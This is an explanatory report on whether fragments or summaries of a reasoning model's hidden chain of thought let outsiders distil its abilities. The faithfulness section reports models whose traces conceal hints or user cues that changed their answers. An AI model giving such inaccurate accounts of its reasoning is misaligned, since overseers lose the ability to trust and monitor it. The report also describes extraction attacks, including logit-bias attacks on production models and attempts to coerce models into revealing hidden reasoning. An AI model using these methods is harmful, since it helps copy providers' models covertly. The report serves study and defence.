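# Whether Fragments of a Model's Chain of Thought Let Others Copy Its Reasoning

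## What is a reasoning trace, and what do model providers show of it?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. A trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). The companies that sell access to the strongest models mostly hide the full trace and show users a summary of it, part of it, or only the answer.

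The companies hide reasoning traces for several reasons, one of which is to make copying harder. A competitor can collect a model's outputs and train another model on them, which researchers call distillation, and reasoning traces are unusually good material for it. Whether hiding the trace helps depends on what an outsider can do with the fragments that remain. An outsider might want to recover the hidden text, find the solution to the problem the model was working on, or build a second model that solves new problems about as well as the first. Success at one of these does not imply success at the others. For example, a good mathematician may solve the problem without learning any of the hidden text.

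### From a question to a training example

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the paper that introduced the Chinese company's reasoning model of that name, prints part of a trace for a competition problem: if $a > 1$, what is the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$? The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and reaches $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$. Some lines later it stops, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts over from the original equation.

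A textbook author would leave out the detour and treat the quartic as a quadratic in $a$ from the start. It then factors into $(x^2 + x + 1 - a)(x^2 - x - a) = 0$. The roots of the second factor and the negative root of the first don't satisfy the original equation, which leaves $x = (\sqrt{4a - 3} - 1)/2$. With $a = 3$ this gives $x = 1$, which is easy to check by hand.

To make a training example, a developer joins the question, the trace and the answer into one text. Supervised fine-tuning then goes through that text token by token. At each position the student (the usual name for the model that learns) assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the student's parameters so that the token actually there becomes more likely. In symbols, training lowers

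$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the trace followed by the answer, $y_{<t}$ is everything in $y$ before position $t$, and $p_S$ is the student's probability. Nothing in the sum separates the answer from the working that leads to it. Every token counts the same, and the trace has far more of them. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, found that R1's traces averaged about 6,130 tokens on questions from a public collection of maths, science, coding and logic problems. The bare answer to the equation above takes perhaps a dozen or two.

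### Where traces come from, and why others want them

The model that supplies the text is the teacher, and it had to learn to write useful traces somehow. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and the training makes its successful attempts more likely. For each question, the company's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, produced 16 attempts. A program checked whether the final answer was right and whether the working stood between the required markers. Nobody graded the working itself. The training procedure then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

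$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The next update makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely.

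R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or more than five million attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, its traces grew longer and it began stopping to re-check its work, though no one had written examples of this.

That is an inefficient way to teach. Under the formula, if all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This will often happen when a small model attempts hard problems. A teacher's trace avoids the problem because it supplies a usable next token at every position, whether or not the student could have found the solution alone. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) similarly describe the student as learning how to break a problem down as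 well as what to answer.

DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into several smaller models, which did better than the ordinary versions of the same models, and released them to the public. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that two of them, built on the openly available Qwen and Llama models, outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini in coding and mathematics. It also reports that distillation produced better small models than applying the same reinforcement learning to them directly. All these systems are long out of date, but the comparison explains much of why providers guard their traces. However, DeepSeek owned the teacher and had every token of its traces, so the result shows the value of full traces but not how much an outsider could do with less.

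Distillation of this kind is ordinary engineering when the teacher's owner agrees to it. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reserves the word "adversarial" for cases where outsiders collect outputs covertly, often in breach of the provider's terms. Security researchers use the broader term "model extraction." *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the basic procedure, in which the attacker sends prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ to a target model $M$, records the outputs $M(x_i)$, and trains a new model to produce outputs as close to them as possible. The attacker never sees the target's parameters. This definition assumes that $M(x_i)$ includes whatever is worth copying, which a provider tries to prevent by hiding the trace.

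### What remains when a provider hides the trace

A provider can hide more or less. For the equation above, the possibilities look like this:

| What the user sees | In the case of the equation |
|---|---|
| Full trace | Every line, including the first attempt, the interruption and the restart |
| Excerpt | One continuous stretch, such as the opening lines up to the quartic |
| Selected steps | The second squaring and the factorisation, say, without the lines between them |
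| Summary | A short account in other words: square twice, factor, discard the false roots |
| Answer only | $(\sqrt{4a - 3} - 1)/2$, possibly with a worked solution |

Reasoning models seldom answer with a bare number, so the label "Answer only" in the last row can mislead. Zhang and colleagues print an example from GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model. The question asks for the number $k$ that makes $k\vec{a} + \vec{b}$ parallel to $\vec{a} - 3\vec{b}$, with $\vec{a} = (1, 2)$ and $\vec{b} = (-3, 2)$. The summary of the hidden reasoning only lists planned steps: work out the two vectors, set up a proportion, solve. The visible answer carries out those steps. It gives the vectors $(k - 3, 2k + 2)$ and $(10, -4)$, writes down the proportion and solves it to get $k = -1/3$. A reader can therefore get the method for this problem from the answer, without seeing the hidden text.

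This is partly by design. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, it acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages and said it was training the model to include useful ideas from the trace in the answer.

Summaries can be fairly long. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini's summaries had a median length of about 592 tokens and a median compression of about 4.2 times. They could calculate the compression because OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens it has billed, even though it does not show them.

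### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show now

OpenAI does not show raw reasoning tokens to customers of its hosted models. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide that uses GPT-5.5 as its main example, developers receive a summary only if they request one. The response includes a count of the hidden tokens, and OpenAI charges for them as it does for visible output. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens. Developers can also get an encrypted copy of the trace, which they can't read but can send back on the next turn so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

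OpenAI makes an exception for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and run, by letting users read its raw trace. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

Anthropic shows less of its models' reasoning than it used to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the company moved to summaries with the Claude 4 models, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which also sells access to Claude. No setting now returns the raw trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, developers can choose between a summary and an empty field, and the empty field is the default on the newer models. A beta option shows only short progress notes that the model writes between tool uses. A separate model writes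 the summaries. On older models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the opening lines are more detailed than the rest, so the user gets something between a summary and an excerpt. On several recent models, a request to print the internal reasoning in the answer may be refused, and Anthropic categorizes such refusals as "reasoning_extraction".

Google hides the full reasoning text of its Gemini models but charges for all of it, and it provides summaries on request. An encrypted signature preserves the reasoning from one turn to the next. Google's *Gemini thinking*, whose examples use Gemini 3.8 Flash, states that every reasoning step in the newer interface has such a signature, though the summary beside it may be empty.

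The three policies are now nearly the same. Providers withhold the raw trace, supply a summary on request, return an encrypted copy and charge for the full trace. Their stated reasons vary more. OpenAI gave the fullest account in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It wanted to monitor traces for signs that a model was manipulating its user, and it thought this would work only if it did not train the model to keep its traces presentable. It did not want to show users these unpolished traces. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Its later guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives only safety as a reason.

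Anthropic writes that summaries give users the benefit of the reasoning while "preventing misuse", and it recommends the empty field for speed, since the answer starts sooner. Google's developer pages present summaries as a way to see into the model's reasoning, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) counts them among the defences against people who tried to coerce Gemini into revealing its full reasoning trace. The report says Google's countermeasures are meant to protect proprietary logic and specialised training data.

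OpenAI and Google are therefore explicitly concerned about copying, and Anthropic's term "misuse" is broad enough to cover it. All three companies also have other concerns. Even if summaries did nothing to prevent distillation, OpenAI would still have its argument about monitoring, and Anthropic would still have its argument about speed.

### How limits on outputs fared before reasoning models

Providers tried, or at least considered, showing less of a model's output long before reasoning traces existed. These early cases are easier to analyse because the outputs are numbers rather than text.

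Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied services on which customers could train simple classifiers and charge others for predictions. A classifier sorts inputs into classes, and nearly all of these services returned a confidence value along with the class label. For logistic regression, a common type of classifier, the confidence is

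$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + \beta)}}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the input and the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $\beta$ are the secret. An attacker who knows $p$ can compute $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equals $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + \beta$. Each query thus gives one linear equation in the unknowns. If the input has $d$ features, $d + 1$ random queries are almost always enough to solve for everything.

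On Amazon's service, the attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds for one model, and 1,485 queries for another. Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, needed a different method that used confidence values to identify paths through the tree. It copied two trees on the service BigML in 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input the researchers tested. The researchers had trained the originals in their own accounts, so they copied no one else's models. Google's minimum price at the time was 50 cents per 1,000 queries, which suggests that the price of access offered little protection.

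Tramèr and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, returning only the label, and found that it slowed copying but did not stop it. An attacker who sees only labels can still search for inputs where a small change flips the label, and so trace the boundary between the classes. Using similar methods, they built copies that agreed with the targets on more than 99% of possible inputs, though this took up to 100 times as many queries. They told the affected services about the attacks in February 2016.

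Eight years later, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked commercial language models through a similar gap. Along with the text, some providers returned log-probabilities for the most likely next tokens, and they let users apply a "logit bias", a number that raises or lowers the score of any chosen token. The last layer of these models takes the model's internal state, a list of $h$ numbers (typically a few thousand), and multiplies it by a matrix $\mathbf{W}$ to get a score for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary, where $l$ may be 100,000. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only $h$ independent directions, whatever the prompts. An attacker who collects more than $h$ of these lists can count the directions to find $h$. The same calculation yields $\mathbf{W}$, up to an unknown $h \times h$ transformation.

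OpenAI showed only the top five tokens, so the researchers had to assemble the full lists piece by piece. In each query, they used the logit bias to push four tokens into the visible five, next to a fixed reference token, and computed the four scores relative to the reference.

For OpenAI's small model ada, they found the width $h = 1{,}024$ with fewer than 2 million queries, for about one dollar, and the whole matrix with fewer than 20 million, for about four dollars. The larger babbage cost 12 dollars. They also recovered the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for roughly 200 and 800 dollars, and OpenAI confirmed the widths on condition that they stay unpublished. The researchers did not try to recover those models' matrices, which they estimated would cost 2,000 and 8,000 dollars.

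Here too, a partial restriction made the attack less efficient. Without any log-probabilities, the researchers' most efficient method needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25, about fifteen times as many. Removing the logit bias altogether would have blocked every version of the attack, but it would also have taken away a tool that developers used to constrain what a model writes. After the researchers disclosed their findings, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Libon and colleagues note that many providers have since restricted log-probabilities, and that Anthropic has also withdrawn a feature that let users write the opening words of a Claude model's response.

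Tramèr and colleagues made working copies of small models. Carlini and colleagues recovered only one layer of a much larger stack, knew of no obvious way to recover the next, and saw no immediate practical use for the one they had. Their paper repeats an older distinction between "fidelity", where the copy matches the target on all inputs, and "accuracy", where it performs as well on some class of tasks. Someone who distils a reasoning model wants accuracy. They do not need the teacher's parameters, and it matters little if the student solves the equation above by a different route. The query counts from 2016 and 2024 therefore do not carry over to reasoning traces. A confidence value gives an exact equation in the model's secret parameters, while a summary of a trace barely constrains them but may still help a student.

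## What would it mean to reconstruct a model's method from fragments?

Suppose a user asks a model to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the hidden trace reads: "Pair the first number with the last: 1 + 100 = 101. The next pair, 2 + 99, also makes 101. There are 50 pairs, so the total is 5050." The provider shows the user one fragment of this trace.

If a model is adding the numbers from 1 to 100, the fragment "pair the first number with the last" reveals its method, and a reader who doesn't know the trick can then find the sum in a minute. The fragment "so the total is 5050" only states the result, but a capable reader can still work out a method from it by noticing that 5050 is 50 × 101, or half of 100 times one more than 100. The same rule correctly gives 10 for the numbers from 1 to 4. Another reader might ignore the fragment and multiply the average, 50.5, by 100.

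None of these readers has the hidden text. Even the one who saw the line about pairing can't tell whether the model made a false start or checked its total. They may not have gained a general skill either. Someone who only knows the rule about half of 100 won't be able to sum 3 + 7 + 11 + … + 399, where pairing still works (50 pairs of 402 make 20,100). The text, the solution and the capability therefore need separate measures.

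### How to measure each goal

For the text, researchers count shared words or tokens. Precision is the share of the reconstruction's words that also occur in the original, and recall is the share of the original's words that also occur in the reconstruction. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Take "pair the first number with the last" as the hidden line, and "add the first number to the last" as a guess at it. Each has seven words and they share five (counting "the" twice), so precision and recall are both 5/7 and F1 is 0.71. Two other guesses show the weakness of the measure:

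| Guess | Shared words | F1 | Does the method work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the first number to the last | 5 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Multiply the average by one hundred | 1 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Pair the first number with the second | 6 | 0.86 | No, the pairs make 3, 7, 11 and so on |

The useless guess has the highest overlap score. Measuring overlap also requires the original reasoning, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Zhang and colleagues could calculate overlap for DeepSeek-R1 but not for GPT-5.4 mini. On DeepSeek-R1, their more realistic attack reached an F1 of about 0.53. They treat overlap as a secondary measure and judge their attack by how well the student model performs.

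Checking a solution to a single problem means checking both the answer and the steps, but many projects check only the answer because only that is easy to automate. For the sum of 1 to 100, a trace that wrongly pairs the first number with the second, instead of with the last, would pass if it still ended in 5050. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found that models working on hard maths problems sometimes jumped to a correct answer through a plainly illogical step. The traces did not acknowledge the jump, though the same model called the step illogical when the researchers asked about it separately.

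For the capability, the measure is the student's score on problems that were not in its training data. A raw score says little about the fragments, since the student could already solve some of the problems and even full traces would not have taught it everything. A more useful number is the retained gain:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{\text{score with fragments} - \text{untrained score}}{\text{score with full traces} - \text{untrained score}}$$

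"Untrained" here means the student as it was before this round of training. A value of 0 means the student learned nothing from the fragments, 1 means it learned as much as it did from the full traces, and a negative value means the fragments made it worse.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 28.3% on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and maths problems, before training. It scored 43.7% after training on R1's full traces and 36.3% after training on traces rebuilt from R1's answers and summaries. Training on the rebuilt traces therefore produced 52% of the gain from training on the full traces (8.0 of 15.4 percentage points).

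The same calculation is unreliable on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. R1's full traces raised Qwen's score only from 71.2% to 72.2%. With the rebuilt traces, Qwen scored 71.8%, a retained gain of 60%. With a second version, rebuilt using a stronger helper model, it scored 74.4%, a retained gain of 320%. Both percentages are fractions of the one-point gain from the full traces, which amounts to five problems. By the usual formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, chance alone moves a score of 72% on 500 problems by about two points, so the ratio mostly reflects noise.

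The ratio can also hide a failure. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the student Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 13.1% to 9.8% after training on full traces and to 8.8% after training on rebuilt ones. Both differences are negative, so the formula gives a retained gain of 130% even though neither kind of training helped. The ratio is worth calculating only where full traces produce an improvement well above the noise, and it should appear next to the raw scores.

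### What the visible material can reveal about the hidden trace

A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits how much of the hidden text anyone can recover. It holds that nothing done to a piece of data can increase the information it carries about something else. Write $T$ for the hidden trace, $F$ for everything the outsider can see, including the question and the answer, and $\hat{T}$ for a trace rebuilt from $F$. If $\hat{T}$ depends on $T$ only through $F$, then

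$$I(T; \hat{T}) \le I(T; F)$$

where the mutual information $I(A; B)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $B$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$.

Suppose the model is equally likely to find the sum by pairing, by a remembered formula, by using the average, or by adding the numbers one at a time. The uncertainty about the method is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The fragment about pairing removes both bits, but the fragment with the total removes neither, because all four methods give 5050. An outsider who has only the total can write a long and convincing trace, but it will use the model's method only one time in four.

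*Probe Before You Preach* (2026), on diagnosing pupils' mistakes in algebra, derives a similar limit for a model that reasons at length about a pupil's answer. If two misconceptions would both produce that answer, further reasoning cannot show which of them the pupil has, though another answer from the pupil might. Likewise, an outsider learns nothing about the hidden trace by writing a longer reconstruction, but may learn something from another query.

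The limit also applies to later stages. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the inequality repeatedly, from a question through a model's internal state to its output. By the same reasoning, a student trained only on $\hat{T}$ cannot have more information about $T$ than $\hat{T}$ had.

Experiments do not always meet the condition that $\hat{T}$ depends on $T$ only through $F$. Zhang and colleagues used a surrogate, a reasoning model with readable traces that stand in for the hidden ones. When R1 was the target, their weaker surrogate was a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so it already had some of R1's tendencies. A surrogate like this has to count as part of $F$.

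### Why this does not cap the student's gain

The inequality limits how much a student can learn about the teacher's hidden procedure. It does not set the same limit on the student's ability to solve problems, because the teacher's outputs are not the student's only source. *Position* (2026), a paper against using large models for every business task, comes close to applying the limit to capability too. It argues that a student cannot extract more task-relevant information than its training material contains, though it calls the inequality behind this "conceptual".

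For example, the outsider who sees only "5050" guesses the hidden method one time in four, but can write out a correct method every time because they already know some arithmetic. An attacker similarly has other models, textbooks and computing power, and the student has whatever it learned before. None of this reveals more about $T$, but any valid trace will serve as training material, whether or not it resembles $T$.

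Computation also matters, and the inequality ignores it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so in the standard theory it carries as much information as the plain text. Any real reader learns far more from the plain text. They therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is able to use:

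$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest average error that any predictor in the family can reach without seeing $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest it can reach after seeing $X$. Error is measured as $-\log$ of the probability given to the true outcome. Processing $X$ can increase the difference between the two, as decryption does. Writing out the working behind a bare answer can do the same. A mathematician may find the working redundant, but a small student model can learn from it and gets little from the answer alone.

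*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned only from the rules and from games against itself. The rules and the training procedure both have short descriptions, so classical measures of information imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, yet it plays better than any human. The same measures seem to imply that synthetic training data is worthless, although developers routinely use it to improve models.

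*Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on reasoning traces it wrote itself, with none from a teacher. When the model's first attempt at a problem failed, the researchers returned to a step where it had been uncertain, showed it the correct final answer and asked for a different step. They then removed the answer while the model finished the trace. They trained the model on the new traces that ended correctly and on its traces from problems it had solved at the first attempt.

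The model was tested on the AIME competition problems of 2024 and 2025, with 33 tries at each. The share it solved at least once rose from 16.9% to 28.1%. A simpler method, which shows the model the answer and asks for one complete trace, reached 26.5%. Aichberger and colleagues trained once per method and reported each model's best checkpoint on the test, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain. The improvement over the starting point is harder to attribute to luck. An attacker could run the same procedure with answers bought from a provider.

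But the attacker's own knowledge has limits. In another part of the study, the model had up to eight more tries at each of 6,200 problems it had first failed. It produced a trace with the right answer for 2,971 of them and nothing usable for the other 3,229. On problems like the unsolved ones, an attacker with no better model depends on what the fragments contain, so the inequality is again a practical constraint.

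### How accurately a trace reports the model's reasoning

The hidden trace may not be an accurate record of the model's method. If the sum from 1 to 100 appeared many times in a model's training data, the model might arrive at 5050 before writing any steps, and the pairing in its trace would be an explanation added afterwards. Researchers call a trace faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. An outsider who recovered an unfaithful trace word for word would still not know how the model reached its answer.

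Most tests of faithfulness use a planted hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes a typical version, in which researchers take questions the model answers correctly, add a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. The score is the fraction of those cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint's influence.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a test of this kind on 12 open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download), using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers. Earlier tests had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Three automatic grading methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about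 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the visible answers, so someone who sees only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a stricter test on 15 open-weight models. They gave each model cues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to them. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cues came through a tool, such as in retrieved emails, than when they appeared in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate it.

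As *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out, these tests mostly plant one known cue and measure one predefined behaviour, so their percentages don't estimate how often ordinary traces mislead. Arcuschin and colleagues used no hints. They gave a range of models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and looked for pairs where a model systematically gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had looked far worse in the 2025 hint tests.

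Other evidence suggests that traces can reflect how a model reasons. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Models often need a trace to solve hard maths problems, the usual material for distillation, though they rarely need one to follow a hint. Anthropic also judged that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 was "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior".

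Even in maths, not every line of a trace contributes to the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied traces that had clearly raised a model's confidence in its answer. They cut each trace off after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. The answer usually settled after a single pivotal sentence, on average around the middle of the trace. The position varied by model, and was 13–23% of the way through for one of Google's Gemma models and 43–68% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

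The researchers then altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the changes were in the part up to the pivotal sentence, and in 95% when they were in the part after it. The later part often contained phrases of doubt and re-checking, which had little effect on the result.

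## How much does a student learn from only part of a trace?

Researchers have often removed parts of reasoning traces and trained students on the rest, mainly because training on long traces takes a lot of computing time. In *EPIC* (Jia, Reisizadeh and colleagues, 2025), training a small model on eight graphics processors took 51.9 hours with full traces and about 34 hours with half of each trace. Such experiments also help estimate how much a provider gives away by showing excerpts, because the researchers had the full traces too and could compare a student trained on the pieces with one trained on everything.

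### Half of each trace, with the answer left in

Jia and colleagues split each trace into steps wherever the text had a blank line. They then kept half of the steps, chosen in one of four ways:

| Version | Steps kept | In a trace of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Head | The first half | 1–50 |
| Tail | The last half | 51–100 |
| Both ends | The first quarter and the last quarter | 1–25 and 76–100 |
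| Random | Half of the steps, drawn at random | Any 50 |

Only the trace was cut, and every training example kept the answer section after it. The head version therefore resembles what a user would see if a provider showed the opening of a trace and then the answer.

One trace, about a ship on a river, shows what the two ends typically contain. The opening names the unknown speeds $v$ and $r$ and writes the ship's speed upstream as $v - r$. The last part finds speeds of 10 and 4 km/h and checks them against the journeys in the question. The both-ends version omits the middle, which contains much of the algebra.

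The main student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model that was already good at maths. Jia and colleagues trained it on two collections of traces. OpenR1Math has 93,000 maths problems with checked answers and traces from DeepSeek-R1. GeneralThought covers many subjects and mixes traces from several companies' models. The scores below are percentages of problems solved.

| Training traces | MATH500, after OpenR1Math | AIME 2024, after OpenR1Math | MATH500, after GeneralThought | AIME 2024, after GeneralThought |
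|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 82.6 | 3.3 | 82.6 | 3.3 |
| Full | 90.2 | 46.7 | 87.0 | 26.7 |
| Head | 89.6 | 33.3 | 85.8 | 26.7 |
| Tail | 84.6 | 33.3 | 75.4 | 13.3 |
| Both ends | 90.2 | 40.0 | 86.0 | 20.0 |
| Random | 88.0 | 33.3 | 58.2 | 0.0 |

Full OpenR1Math traces raised the student's MATH500 score by 7.6 points. The head alone raised it by 7.0 points, or 92% of that gain, and the tail alone raised it by 2.0, or 26%. Random steps gave 71% of the gain, and the head and tail together gave 100%. On AIME, the head, the tail and random steps each gave 69% of the gain from full traces, and the head and tail together gave 85%.

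The AIME figures are much less precise. The test has 30 problems, so scores of 33.3% and 46.7% correspond to 10 and 14 correct answers. Jia and colleagues say they sampled 32 responses per problem, but every score in the table corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, which an average over 32 responses would rarely produce. The students also had a limit of 9,000 tokens, and their AIME responses averaged more than 7,000, so some responses probably hit the limit. The AIME scores after training on OpenR1Math clearly show that training on any of these halves was much better than no training, but they are too imprecise to rank the halves. On MATH500, where a score of 90% varies by about 1.3 points by chance, training on the tail was clearly worse than training on the full trace, but training on the head was not.

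Training on the random version gives the least predictable results. On OpenR1Math it was nearly as good as training on the full traces, but on GeneralThought the student scored 24 points lower on MATH500 than before training and solved no AIME problems. Jia and colleagues do not explain the difference. If a provider showed a random selection of steps, neither the provider nor an outsider could be sure beforehand whether the selection would be useful for training.

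Heads lost their advantage over tails on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. After training on OpenR1Math, the student scored 43.9% with tails, 40.4% with heads and 38.4% with full traces, compared with 34.9% before training. The test's limit of 4,000 tokens per response may be part of the reason. The student trained on tails averaged about 3,470 tokens per response, while the one trained on full traces averaged about 3,820, so the first probably finished more often.

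Jia and colleagues repeated the both-ends version with two other students. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no special maths training, retained 98% of the gain on MATH500, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which comes from a different developer, retained 90%.

### Deleted words and replaced text

Jia and colleagues used TokenSkip, which scores each token's importance, to delete the least important half of the tokens throughout the traces rather than whole steps. With OpenR1Math, the student scored 81.0% on MATH500, slightly below its untrained score, and 23.3% on AIME. With GeneralThought, it scored only 58.4% on MATH500 and zero on AIME. Its AIME responses after training on GeneralThought averaged exactly 9,000 tokens, the maximum, so it never finished one. Jia and colleagues suggest that TokenSkip removes words such as "wait" that connect one thought to the next.

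They also kept the trace at its original length but replaced the text of its middle half with random sentences from Wikipedia, leaving only words like "wait" and "hmm" in place. The student still scored 89.4% on MATH500, a retained gain of 89%, so it evidently got most of its improvement on this test from the rest of the trace and the answer. Replacing the head or the tail did more damage, and replacing the whole trace did far more.

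The same paper offers evidence on whether a student learns more from a fragment that carries more information about the full trace. Jia and colleagues used a small language model to turn the traces into lists of numbers, then estimated the mutual information between each cut version and the original. Both ends together scored 8.70, almost the same as the full trace's 8.77. The head scored 4.85, random steps 4.57 and the tail 3.05. By this estimate, the head carries little more than half as much information as both ends, yet the students trained on them were only 0.6 points apart on MATH500. Heads and random steps had similar scores, yet they produced students almost 28 points apart on GeneralThought, which the estimate did not cover. How much a fragment reveals about the hidden text is therefore a poor guide to how much a student will learn from it.

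### Lighter cuts and stronger students

Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, used newer and in one case larger students, and cut much less from the traces. One of their collections was an updated version of s1K, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with traces from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Traces in the updated version averaged 234 steps, and they kept the first 200, the last 200, or 100 from each end. In the other collection, OpenThoughts3, traces averaged 461 steps, and they kept 400. Traces shorter than the limit stayed whole, and the version that kept both ends lost about 20% of its tokens in total.

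The table gives the average score on AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH500.

| Student and training data | Full | Beginning | End | Both ends | Random steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1K | 73.5 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 75.2 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, s1K | 63.9 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, OpenThoughts3 | 65.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 67.5 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, OpenThoughts3 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 60.0 | 57.5 |

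Students trained on both ends of the trace did better than those trained on the full trace in every row, and Hwang and colleagues argue that the middle makes training harder. But the differences are small. On AIME, with three attempts at each of 30 problems, the advantage was between two and four correct answers out of 90. A safer conclusion is that the students did not need the missing middle fifth. Losing the beginning of the trace was consistently worse than losing the end, as in Jia and colleagues' MATH500 results.

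Hwang and colleagues don't report how the model scored on these three tests before training, but Muennighoff and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged about 53.2% on them. The two groups used the same evaluation software with slightly different settings, so the comparison is approximate. With that average as the baseline, the retained gain is about 101% for the beginning of a trace, 92% for the end and 87% for random steps.

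The result also held for programming. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 4.3% of the problems before training, 38.4% after training on full traces and 38.5% after training on both ends.

To explain why the middle mattered so little, Hwang and colleagues looked at attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens when it writes the next one. While writing an answer, the model gave most weight to the beginning and end of its trace. The researchers then had a model write full traces for 100 GPQA-Diamond questions, deleted a stretch from the beginning, middle or end, and had the model write its answers again. The answers changed least when the deleted stretch came from the middle.

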